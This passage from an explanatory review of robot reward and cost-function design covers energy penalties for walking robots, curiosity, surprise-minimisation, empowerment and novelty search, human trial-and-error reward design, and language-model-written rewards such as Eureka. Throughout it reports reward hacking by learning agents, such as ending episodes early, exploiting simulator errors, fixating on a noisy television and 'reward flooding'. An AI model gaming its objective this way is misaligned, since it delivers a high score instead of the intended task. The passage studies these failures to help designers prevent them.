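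In simulation on flat ground, robots trained with this method followed speed commands better than those trained with any of the nine fixed weights tested. At low speeds they used somewhat more energy than robots trained with the best fixed weight, as expected from a method that puts the task first. On rough ground they used less energy than the tuned alternative and did better on the task at 0.4 metres per second and above. The designers still needed a survival bonus, since a robot penalized only for energy use can reduce its total penalty by ending the episode early.

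Peri and colleagues achieve a similar priority with one policy. At each training step, they compute the change to the neural network that would most improve the task score, g_R, and the change that would most reduce energy, g_E. They then remove from g_E whatever lies along g_R:

g_E − (g_R·g_E / g_R·g_R) g_R

If g_R is (1, 0) and g_E is (−0.5, 1), saving energy would partly undo progress on the task. The formula reduces g_E to (0, 1), which doesn't affect the task score for a small step. The method also keeps the energy change from being larger than the task change.

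Across the simulated tasks, this cut energy use by 64 per cent on average compared with training without an energy term, at similar task performance. A real Go2 drew about 20 per cent less current than with the best hand-tuned penalty when walking, though not when standing.

Protecting the task score helps only to the extent that the score describes the task. Many gaits match a commanded speed equally well, and the method can choose whichever scores best on the other reward terms. When Peri and colleagues first tried it with conventional gait terms and no limit on body height, one robot stood as tall as it could. This reduced the torque in its joints but left them little room to move, so the robot took short, rapid steps to keep up its speed. Another policy walked on two legs and dragged the other two. They got a usable gait by adding a reward for resembling recordings of the Go2's factory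 controller, so here too, part of the specification came from a controller that could already walk.

### Which energy to count

Those robots minimised the sum of their joint torques, one of several stand-ins for energy. Peri and colleagues chose it because a motor's current is roughly proportional to its torque. Mechanical power, which Fu and colleagues used, is zero when a motor holds a joint still, even though the motor is drawing current.

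Mechanical power is negative when a motor brakes a moving joint, so a reward equal to minus the power would be positive during braking. The robot could then earn reward by absorbing energy that came from small errors in the simulated contact between foot and ground. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) uses the absolute value of the power to prevent this.

The choice of cost function can affect a robot's best design as well as its best gait. *Comparison of Cost Functions for Electrically Driven Running Robots* (Remy, Buffinton and Siegwart, 2012) computed the best running gait for a simulated one-legged hopper under five cost functions. The hopper had springs between its motors and joints, so a motor could store energy for the leg to use later. Depending on the cost function, the motors added energy at different points in the hop, and the best gear ratio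 differed by a factor of two.

Remy and colleagues found that cost functions based only on force were unsuitable for this kind of robot and that, contrary to common belief, heat lost in the motors was not the main use of energy. This means that a measure of energy that suits one robot may lead to the wrong gait or gearbox on another. The result does not directly contradict Peri and colleagues' use of torque, since their quadruped has no such springs.

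## Robots given one general drive: curiosity, predictability or control

The cost function in the walking experiments combined an energy penalty with a commanded speed. Some researchers have tried to remove the task altogether by giving a robot a single drive that would suit any body in any surroundings, such as to learn, to avoid surprises, or to keep control over what it senses. The designer would then not have to choose postures, subgoals or weights, and so could not get them wrong.

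### Living off an energy balance

A physical robot of the late 1990s came close to having a single general drive, based on energy. It alternated between doing a job and recharging. Its first learning criterion tracked energy over whole cycles of work and recharging, which gave some measure of the robot's efficiency.

This kind of feedback arrives late. If a cycle lasted ten minutes and the robot made ten decisions a second, it would have only one number with which to judge 6,000 decisions. The robot's designer argued that emergencies and the most basic behaviours needed fast, strong feedback, comparable to pain. A second criterion therefore tracked short-term changes in energy consumption.

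With both criteria, the robot learned to avoid obstacles by touch and by infrared, and to recharge by driving towards a light. It combined simple sensor processes with basic movements, which made the search much smaller than for a neural network starting from scratch. The fast signal could hardly have replaced the slow one, because a parked robot uses very little energy.

### Curiosity as prediction error

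In its simplest form, curiosity rewards an agent for failing to predict what it will see next. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the reward

r = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a)

Here x is the current image, a is the action, x′ is the next image and φ(x′) is a short numerical summary of it. The reward is higher when the prediction model assigns a lower probability to the next summary. The model trains alongside the agent, so familiar places stop yielding reward and the agent has to go somewhere new to get more.

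Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, without game scores or any signal that a game had ended. One version outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. Another agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros., and a simulated robot with eight joints learned a motion like walking. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because it would have sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

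Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity worked because game designers lay out levels to lead players on to new things, so seeking novelty often means making progress. In some games it did not, and the curious agent scored worse than random play. Warehouses and kitchens are not laid out this way, so the result may not carry over to robots working there.

### The noisy television

A more basic problem with rewarding prediction error is that random events keep earning reward even when the model is perfect. The expected reward for a random event equals its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. If a button on a remote control brings up one of 30 equally likely pictures, each press earns an average of log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits, no matter how many times the robot has pressed it, while a corridor that the model has learned earns nothing.

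Burda and colleagues ran this thought experiment in a simulated maze of nine rooms. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while one that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

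In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) later described this agent as switching channels forever, which overstates the result. But their own experiments produced a clearer failure without a television. They put agents in randomly generated 3D mazes with no task reward and measured how much ground each one covered. The agents' standard actions included firing a weapon.

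| Agent | Area score | Area score with firing removed |
|---|---|---|
| No reward of any kind | 191 | 217 |
| Curiosity as prediction error | 72 | 87 |
| Curiosity as reachability | 475 | 492 |
| Direct reward for entering new map cells | 796 | 795 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error covered less than half as much ground as one that acted at random. It fired until it ran out of ammunition, because each shot changed the picture in ways its model predicted poorly. Without the weapon, it got stuck near walls with varied textures. Savinov and colleagues suspect that small movements there change the view the most.

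They also tested agents with a task reward while random noise filled a quarter of the view. The curious agent's score fell from 23.8 to 7.7, and the score of an agent without curiosity fell from 27.0 to 11.6. So much of the drop came from the noise itself, which makes the maze harder to see, and only part came from curiosity.

### Repairs to curiosity

The problem is as old as the method. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 1991, along with the first repair, which was to reward the reduction in error over time:

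r = error before learning − error after learning

Under this rule, a robot gets no reward on average for watching random images on a television, because its model never gets better at predicting them. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a robot that used this reward in the Playground Experiment. The robot chose the actions that most improved its predictions of their consequences, and its behaviour developed in structured stages that nobody had programmed.

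A simulation in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) shows how much the choice of formula matters. It used a grid of 900 cells, each showing 200 black or white pixels. In half of the cells the pixels changed at random on every visit, and in the other half a model could learn them. The simulation tested two curiosity rewards that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. After 35,000 steps with the first, the model's error on the learnable half was 7.11. Guessing 0.5 for every pixel gives an error of √(200 × 0.25) = 7.07, so the model had learned practically nothing there. With the second reward, presumably the one based on improvement, the error fell to 2.94.

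Another fix computes prediction errors only on features that the agent's actions can affect. The agent then ignores a television that flickers by itself, but not one it can change with a remote control. This problem appeared in both Burda's maze and the case of the firing agent.

The reachability reward of Savinov and colleagues replaces prediction with memory. The agent gets a bonus only for a view it could not have reached within about five actions from any view already in its memory. Switching a television to a new channel takes one action, so it earns nothing. The method also got a simulated four-legged robot to move around, but the researchers first had to cover the floor with tiles in 190 random textures, because a plain floor gave the robot nothing new to see. They also ended the episode if the robot's body rose too high or sank too low.

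*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) calls watching the television a reward-hacking policy and shows how to apply Ng and colleagues' potential-based method to it. If the prediction error is the potential, the agent gains reward when it turns to the screen and loses it when it looks away, so continued watching adds nothing. The paper also warns that a novelty bonus that works when the screen repeats a few pictures can still trap the agent if the screen keeps showing new ones.

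Even a perfect measure of exploration can conflict with a task. Savinov and colleagues gave one agent its true position and rewarded it for every new map cell it visited. In a game where the task was to collect good objects, the agent sometimes ran around too much and left some of them behind.

### Minimising surprise and the dark room

The opposite drive is to make the world predictable. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things act to keep their surprise low, with surprise defined as

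surprise = −log p(s | m)

where s is a sensation and m is the organism's model of the world. Free energy is a quantity that is never smaller than surprise, so reducing it puts a ceiling on surprise. Critics replied that the best policy would then be to find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

Thornton, Friston and Clark (2012) debate this objection as a theorist, a physicist and a philosopher in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Friston answers that the quantity to minimise is H(s | m), the average surprise given the animal's model m, and not H(s), the entropy of the sensations alone, which is low in a dark room. An animal whose model predicts a rich, changing environment finds a dark room very surprising and leaves. Animals that live in caves have evolved to expect the dark, so they stay.

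For example, suppose a robot's camera shows either darkness or one of eight equally common views of a lit room. Without a model, darkness has an entropy of 0 bits and the lit room has log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the robot should choose darkness. Now suppose the robot has a model that expects darkness 5 per cent of the time and divides the other 95 per cent equally among the eight views.

| Expected share of darkness | Surprise in the dark | Surprise in the lit room | Where the robot stays |
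|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 4.3 bits | 3.1 bits | Lit room |
| 50 per cent | 1.0 bit | 4.0 bits | Dark room |

The reply works, but somebody has to choose the one number in the model that determines where the robot goes, and that number has the same effect as a reward for light.

The point holds for any cost function on sensor readings, not just for light. Take any cost c(s) over a finite set of readings and define the robot's expectations as

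p(s | m) = exp(−c(s)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The surprise, in natural logarithms, is then c(s) + log Z. Since log Z is the same for every reading, minimising surprise is identical to minimising c. A designer can therefore write any such cost function, including a badly flawed one, as a set of expectations. For a robot, the general principle leaves the whole problem of specification where it was.

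This is fairly explicit in later versions of the reply. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives an aversion to dehydration as an example of a prior belief that defines what an animal finds surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* distinguishes agents with prior preferences from those without, and relies on the preferences to keep an agent out of the dark room.

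The designer still has to choose some of the robot's expectations, even if the robot learns from experience. Suppose the initial 5 per cent expectation of darkness is based on 20 past readings, one dark and 19 spread evenly over eight lit views. After two more dark readings, darkness has a count of 3, while each lit view has 19/8, or about 2.4. Darkness is now less surprising than any single lit view, so the robot has a reason to stay in the dark. To prevent this, the designer has to decide which expectations to protect from learning.

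Thornton makes a similar objection with four imaginary camera robots at a football stadium. All four minimise surprise and have a blob of pink pixels in their images, but they calculate probabilities differently. The first crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges. The second expects images made of blobs and does nothing. The third expects strong local texture, so it wanders off and ends up in front of a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

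Friston answers that only one possible model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a robot designer would select it. Clark objects that somebody still has to choose a niche and a period over which to average. Clark's objection seems right for robot design. The second robot has very low surprise but films nothing useful, so a designer who wants good football coverage has to select robots for that.

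Friston compares the free-energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which does not by itself give the course of a river. His principle could still be right as a theory of living things, because natural selection could have supplied their expectations. A robot has no evolutionary history, so its designer has to provide a substitute. Roboticists have also met a version of the dark room in practice. *Empowerment*, a 2013 review by Salge, Glackin and Polani, notes that rewards for predictability tend to settle agents in stable, easily predicted surroundings, so researchers have to add something to keep the behaviour varied.

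### Empowerment

A third proposal is to keep as many options open as possible. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), wanted a measure that designers would not have to rewrite for every robot. They defined empowerment as the greatest amount of information that an agent's next n actions could carry into its later sensor reading:

E = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S)

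Aⁿ is the sequence of n actions, S is the sensor reading after the last of them, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about the other. The maximum runs over all ways of choosing the actions. When every action has a certain outcome, the formula reduces to

E = log₂(number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about)

A robot on a grid senses its position and can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. In two steps, it can reach 13 cells from open floor, 9 from beside a long wall and 6 from a corner.

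| Position | Cells within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside a wall | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |

A robot that maximises empowerment therefore leaves corners, although the formula has no term for them. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment over five steps. On open floor, the agent could reach 61 cells in that time, which gave 5.93 bits. A fixed box slightly lowered empowerment nearby because it blocked some paths. A box that the agent could push and see raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, because each final position of the box counted as a different outcome. A pushable box that the agent could not see made no difference.

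Empowerment handles the noisy television well. If a button brings up a random picture, the agent can control whether the picture changes but not which one appears, so the choice between pressing and not pressing gives the agent at most 1 bit of empowerment. A working television is more of a problem, because with 100 buttons for 100 channels, a single press offers log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, more than the agent gets from taking five steps across open floor. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives a similar example of an animal in total darkness that can produce a flash its own eyes detect. Evolution for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful.

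Empowerment also counts what the agent could do, even if it never does it, so a robot can reach the best position in a room and stay there. The main limit, according to Salge and colleagues, is that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek a goal unless the goal itself offers many options. A socket in a corner is a poor position by this measure, even if the robot's job is to plug something into it.

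Designers still have to make choices when they give a robot a general drive. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a matrix to select which parts of the world's state the agent seeks to control, and adds sensor noise to keep the measured amount of control finite. Without noise, a robot that could move continuously would have infinitely many distinguishable positions. The matrix and the noise level determine which differences count as options, so designers use them to specify some of what a task reward would otherwise specify.

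### The cost of looking ahead

Empowerment takes a lot of computation because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length. With five actions, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of five steps and about 9.8 million of ten. A robot that acts every 50 milliseconds, like the simulated Lego arm, takes 20 steps a second, so looking one second ahead means considering about 95 trillion sequences.

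In a simple grid, a program can count the reachable cells. When outcomes are uncertain, it needs the probability of every outcome for every sequence of actions. The standard method, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, starts with all sequences equally likely and repeatedly gives more weight to those whose outcomes are easiest to tell apart from the others. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls the calculation "notoriously expensive", and researchers usually approximate it. One shortcut keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most and extends those.

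In 2013, Salge and colleagues knew of very little use of empowerment on real robots beyond a basic demonstration on a robot dog. Published trials on physical robots still seem scarce, and recent work tends to be theory and simulation. Some of it applies the measure to people instead of robots. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates how much influence a person keeps over future events when a robot follows a given policy.

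### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, went further and removed the objective from the search. Their method, novelty search, scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from earlier behaviour:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + ... + dist(x, μₖ)]

The μ's are the k most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of past ones. In the maze experiments, a robot's behaviour was its final position, so a controller scored well if its robot ended up where few others had.

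Robots in a maze are usually scored on how close they get to the goal, which can lead evolution into a dead end, as with the light-seeking robot and its lamp. To get out, the robots would first have to score worse. Under novelty search, the dead end stops earning a high score once many robots have ended up there, because it is no longer new. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search significantly outperformed objective-based search in the maze and in evolving a two-legged walker.

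*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) repeated the maze test with 50 runs on each of four mazes. Novelty search solved the medium maze in 49 runs and the hard one in 48. On two still harder mazes it succeeded in 39 and 24 runs, even with more than three times as many generations.

A maze suits novelty search because its walls limit the robot's possible final positions. Without an outer wall, a robot could always score well by driving farther away. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, and that describing behaviour is the most challenging part of the method.

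By choosing how to describe behaviour, the designer puts back much of what the missing objective would have specified. Final position suits a maze because the task is to get somewhere. If the designer divided the maze into 100 areas and also recorded the robot's final heading in 36 directions, there would be 3,600 behaviours to try, and most of the added variety would be robots facing different ways in the same places. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) warns that novelty search can perform poorly when the behaviour space is very large or includes features unrelated to the task. It deals with this by adding a task score back into the search.

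### Which failures better computing would cure

Faults in a drive can be separated from faults in its approximation by asking which would remain if a robot could calculate the drive perfectly. An agent rewarded for prediction error would still be attracted to the random television, as Burda and colleagues point out, so that fault is in the drive. The fault that keeps an agent stuck at a textured wall probably comes from the approximation. The wall does not change during an episode, and a better model could learn to predict how it looks from each position.

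The energy-driven robot's need for a second signal also looks like a practical problem. The slow criterion described the robot's efficiency well enough but gave the learning algorithm too little information. Novelty search has the opposite problem. Its distances are easy to calculate, and its main failures come from the choice of behaviours to compare. For a robot that minimises surprise, perfect calculation would only make it follow its expectations more exactly, including any mistaken ones.

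Some of empowerment's faults lie in the drive itself, and others come from limited calculation. Even with perfect calculation, a robot would value useless flashes and place no value on a task that has no effect on its own options. But perfect calculation could make it value a charger in a corner, because a robot with a flat battery has no options. If the battery lasts an hour, the robot would have to look ahead 72,000 steps of 50 milliseconds to take this into account.

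But looking further ahead can also remove the differences that guide the robot. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that looks 100 steps ahead in a maze of 100 cells. It can reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 everywhere and gives it no reason to prefer any position. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". A short horizon keeps the calculation feasible and lets empowerment differ between positions, but the designer has to choose its length.

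## Writing cost functions by trial and error, by engineers and by language models

Designers rarely get a cost function right the first time. They write one, watch what the robot does, change a term or a weight, and try again. Booth, Knox and colleagues report in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that 92 per cent of the 24 reinforcement learning practitioners they surveyed had designed their latest reward this way. Language models can now do much of the writing and revising, but someone still has to decide which attempt was best.

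### Steering a humanoid by changing its cost function

*An integrated system for real-time Model Predictive Control of humanoid robots* (Erez, Lowrey and colleagues, University of Washington, 2013) describes a controller for a simulated Atlas humanoid in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The operator picked a cost function from a menu and could change the weights at any time, even while the robot was moving. The robot planned half a second ahead and updated its plan about every 30 milliseconds.

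The cost for standing penalised off-centre balance, a tilted or twisted body, and a torso higher or lower than 1.2 metres. Other terms had a weight of zero until the operator raised it. One measured the distance from a hand to a target. If the operator raised that term's weight while the target was out of reach, the robot stepped towards the target, although the standing cost had no term for stepping.

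Harder movements needed more detailed cost functions. Because the robot planned only a short way ahead, it got up from the floor by springing straight up, which could have broken a real robot. The team therefore wrote a series of cost functions that took it through all fours, kneeling and crouching. They used six stages for getting into a car. Three people designed and tuned all the cost functions in about three weeks.

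Erez and colleagues would have preferred simpler costs, but the computers of the time could not plan far enough ahead to find complex movements with them. They explain that an abstract cost can be enough when the planning horizon is long, because the planner can calculate an action's later benefits, but when the horizon is short, the designer has to put some of those benefits into the cost function. They also warn that a cost written for walking on flat ground may be too specific for uneven ground.

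### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards. The participants were 17 doctoral students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings for a simple simulated task.

The agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The true score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it was not hungry. Participants set the reward by choosing only four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table compares the true score with one participant's reward.

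| Situation | True score | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 |

Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the participant's ranking looks sensible. Suppose the food is nine moves from the water. On a lucky trip, the agent walks to the food for nine steps at 0.3 each, eats for about ten steps at 1.0 each until it gets thirsty, and walks back for nine steps at −1.0 each. That adds up to roughly 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 a step. An agent that drinks all the time earns about 0.3 a step, but its true score is zero because it never eats.

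This kind of mistake was common. Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when the corners were opposite. The other 16 (53 per cent) failed to express the task in at least one layout. Most participants (83 per cent) had ranked the four situations by how good each seemed, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. The designers of the circling bicycle and the brick-holding arm had run into the same problem. Almost everyone in the study also added rewards for partial progress, although the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone.

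Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, which here means tuning a reward so closely to one learning algorithm that it works poorly with others. In a separate computer experiment, they trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the true score the agents achieved. They then changed the learning rate or the discount factor and ranked the rewards again. The rank correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One reward gave about 139,000 hunger-free steps over training with the algorithm DDQN, but only about 15,000 with another algorithm, A2C.

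The researchers checked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68 per cent) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person's discarded reward scored about 138,000 with DDQN, while the submitted one scored about 1,000.

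The 68 per cent figure comes from a broad test, in which a reward counted as overfitted if an earlier attempt beat it with a different algorithm, even if the reward suited the participant's own algorithm perfectly. The figure is therefore better evidence that rewards transfer poorly between algorithms than that the participants chose badly. The 53 per cent figure is more worrying because it does not depend on how well any algorithm learned. But both figures come from one artificial task, and most of the participants were students.

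Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once to state the real problem and once as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. The two can then differ without the designer confusing them.

### A better cost for a short-sighted planner

The same separation can help a robot that plans its movements. *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (Jain, Chan and colleagues, 2021) shows that a planner with limited foresight can do better on the true cost when it is given a different one to minimize, called a surrogate cost.

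In one of their simulations, a car is stuck behind a slower one. Suppose following it costs 1 per step, and changing lanes costs 6 once and nothing afterwards. Over a 15-step drive, following costs 15, so the car should change lanes. A planner that plans only five steps ahead compares 5 with 6 and keeps the car in its lane. It makes the same comparison at every step, so the car never changes lanes.

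Adding a penalty of 0.5 for each step in the current lane raises the cost of following to 7.5 over five steps, so the planner changes lanes. The penalty is not part of what the designer wants, but it reduces the true cost of the drive from 15 to 6.

Jain and colleagues searched for such surrogates automatically. An evolutionary algorithm proposed sets of weights, and the program scored each set by the true cost of a drive simulated with it. After 85 candidates, the best surrogate had reduced the true cost by 86 per cent in the slow-car scenario. A common remedy, a learned estimate of the costs beyond the horizon, reduced it by 60 per cent.

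Surrogates also helped with other planner weaknesses. In a second scenario, the car had to merge to the right, but another car was in the way. The planner, which improved its plan through small changes, never found the solution of slowing down first. A surrogate fixed this and reduced the true cost by 24 per cent. In a third scenario, a slow car ahead could move into either lane. Planning with the true cost made the robot car slow down and commit to a lane too early. The surrogate made it wait to see which lane became free, which reduced the cost by 49 per cent.

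The surrogate for merging had a lower penalty for collisions than the true cost. It worked in that scenario, but an engineer who read it as a statement of priorities would underestimate how much collisions matter, and it might be dangerous elsewhere. In the third scenario, surrogates tuned on fewer than five starting positions often did worse than the true cost from new positions, although those tuned on more than five consistently did better. A designer who tunes a cost function by hand on a few test cases runs the same risk.

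### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer tests a reward in certain settings, but the robot may later encounter others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the settings they had in mind, rather than as a complete definition of what they wanted.

Their example is a robot that has to reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. Its designer never thought about lava, so the reward gives no useful guidance on it. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training setting:

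P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β describes how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

For a small example, suppose there are three candidates for the true reward:

- dirt is better than grass, and lava is harmless
- dirt is better than grass, and lava is disastrous
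- grass is better than dirt.

The designer could have written "prefer dirt" or "prefer grass" and chose "prefer dirt". Suppose that on the training map, which has no lava, the dirt route is worth 3 and the grass route 1 under both candidates that prefer dirt, and that these values are swapped under the third, which prefers grass. With β = 1, a designer who prefers dirt would write "prefer dirt" with probability e³/(e³ + e¹) = 0.88, and one who prefers grass would write it with probability 0.12. If the three candidates were equally likely beforehand, the two that prefer dirt now have a probability of 47 per cent each, and the third has 6 per cent.

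The written reward nearly rules out a preference for grass but gives no information about lava. Suppose that at a new site, a shortcut across lava scores 5 if lava is harmless and −100 if it is disastrous, while a detour on dirt scores 3 either way. A robot that plans for the worst of the two likely candidates takes the detour. Averaging over candidates would be less safe in general, because a candidate that gives lava a large reward could cancel out one that gives it a large penalty.

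Inverse reward design can also prevent some gaming. In another test, the robot had two sensors that always gave matching readings during training. At the new site, some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A robot that optimized its reward as written could head for these squares if the reward relied on the sensor that registered them as the target. With the method, the robot went to the target that both sensors detected.

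In simulated grid worlds, the method reduced how often the robot entered lava, even when the robot had no lava detector and had to work from raw sensor features. The method worked much less well when a classifier had already labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

The main drawback is that a cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have liked. The true reward also has to be among the candidates, or close to one of them. And the robot has to work out what behaviour many different rewards would have produced in training, which takes a lot of computation.

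The experiment with food and water partly supports the method's assumption, since more rewards worked in the easy layouts than in all of them. But the formula treats a designer's mistakes as random, while most participants made the same mistake: they ranked situations and forgot that rewards accumulate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model systematic errors. The method should work better with a deliberate surrogate cost, because its inferences are based on the behaviour a reward produces and not directly on the weights, but the robot would need to know which planner the designer used.

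### One reward for each environment

Changing a weight to fix a robot's behaviour in one room can spoil it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and combine them afterwards. They treat each reward as a separate piece of evidence, using the formula from inverse reward design, and multiply the probabilities:

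P(true reward | all written rewards) ∝ P(true reward) × P(reward 1 | true reward) × ... × P(reward N | true reward)

Suppose a robot arm takes the right path in one room if it weights avoiding a vase at least twice as heavily as avoiding the table. In another room, it needs to weight avoiding a person at least three times as heavily as avoiding the table. A designer can easily meet either condition alone. The method then favours weights that meet both, and the designer never has to adjust all three weights at once.

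Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 online participants on grid worlds and 60 on a simulated arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Participants set the weights with sliders. The new method took 51 per cent less time on average than writing one reward for all environments. It also reduced regret, the true reward lost by not behaving optimally, by 70 per cent in new environments.

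In further tests on grid worlds with five types of terrain, the method helped most when each environment contained three or four of them. When all five were present, designers still had to balance every type, and when there were only two, the problem was easy with or without the method. The method clearly saved time when designers worked with five environments, but any saving was unclear with three, seven or nine.

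The researchers showed participants the desired path and asked them to find weights that produced it. This made the results comparable, but participants did not have to decide what the robot should do, which is a large part of a real designer's job. The method makes it easier to turn a known preference into numbers, but it would not help with a danger that appears in none of the environments.

### Eureka: a language model in the loop

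In 2023 researchers at NVIDIA and several universities automated the cycle of writing, training and revising. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to write reward functions as computer code. The method works as follows:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. It writes 16 reward functions.
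2. For each one that runs, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy in simulation.
3. A separate fitness function scores the trained policies, and the program keeps the reward that produced the best one.
4. The program reports to the language model how the fitness score and each term of that reward changed during training.
5. The language model writes 16 new versions, and the cycle repeats.

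For each task, the researchers ran five searches of five rounds each, for up to 400 rewards in total. Step 4 matters because a single score does not show which term caused a problem. When the researchers gave the language model only the fitness score, results fell by 29 per cent on average on one of their two sets of tasks.

In one example from the paper, a robot hand has to turn an object. An early reward added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, which would reward the hand for staying away. A later version used exp(−10 × distance), which is highest when a finger touches the object, and included a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

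Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot, and the average normalised improvement was 52 per cent. A simulated hand trained in stages with Eureka's rewards also learned to spin a pen. Some of the best rewards had little in common with the human ones, and a few were negatively correlated with them. Like the surrogate costs for driving, these rewards were useful for training but did not accurately describe what people wanted.

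The comparison with human experts was somewhat uneven. Eureka selected its rewards using the same fitness score that the researchers then used to compare them with the human ones, but the training settings had been chosen to suit the human rewards. The result shows that a language model with enough computing time can find rewards that raise a given score, though it doesn't establish that the score was right.

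### Successors, and gaming in generated rewards

Eureka's results are now mainly of historical interest, but newer systems still use it as a baseline. Some improve the feedback, such as *RDA* (2026), which analyses the robot's visible behaviour to find out which part of the task failed, whereas Eureka uses only numbers. Others change how they search for rewards. *MLREF* (2026) reuses parts of earlier rewards, and compares its results with those of Eureka and of a method that explores possible rewards as a branching tree.

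Other methods don't use a reward. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a language model rewrites the robot's controller after each trial. This takes much less computation than training a policy for every revision, but peak performance is lower on some tasks. In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model also writes the controller, while a second model looks for scenes in which the controller fails. The resulting programs, refined only in simulation, succeeded in 92.5 per cent of trials on four new tasks with a real arm.

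*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined rewards that a language model wrote in a single attempt for small grid worlds, and found two common faults. One is "reward flooding", in which the agent collects a lot of reward for partial progress but rarely completes the task, much like the arm that held on to its brick. The other is that the language model misunderstands the data or commands that the simulator provides.

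A generated reward could lead to a lower success rate than the original sparse reward alone. On a task that involved crossing a gap in lava, agents succeeded 64 per cent of the time with only the sparse reward and 38 per cent with a one-shot generated reward. On a harder task, where the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, the success rate was 2.3 per cent with the sparse reward and 97.6 per cent with a generated reward that the language model had revised up to three times.

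To guide the revisions, Wang and colleagues ran a short training test and flagged a reward as suspicious if its average was above 0.5 while the success rate was below 20 per cent, which directly checks for a high score without the intended result. Much of the improvement, though, came from giving the language model a list of common faults. When the versions with and without revision had the same list and the same description of the simulator, the benefit of revision varied between tasks and models, and none of the six comparisons was statistically reliable.

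The check also needs a separate measure of success. On two simulated running robots, whose tasks had no clear point of success, the original version of the check raised false alarms and made the feedback worse. Most of the evidence comes from grid worlds, so it does not show how often generated rewards for robots get gamed. It does suggest that language models make some of the same mistakes as human designers.

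### Who writes the selecting score

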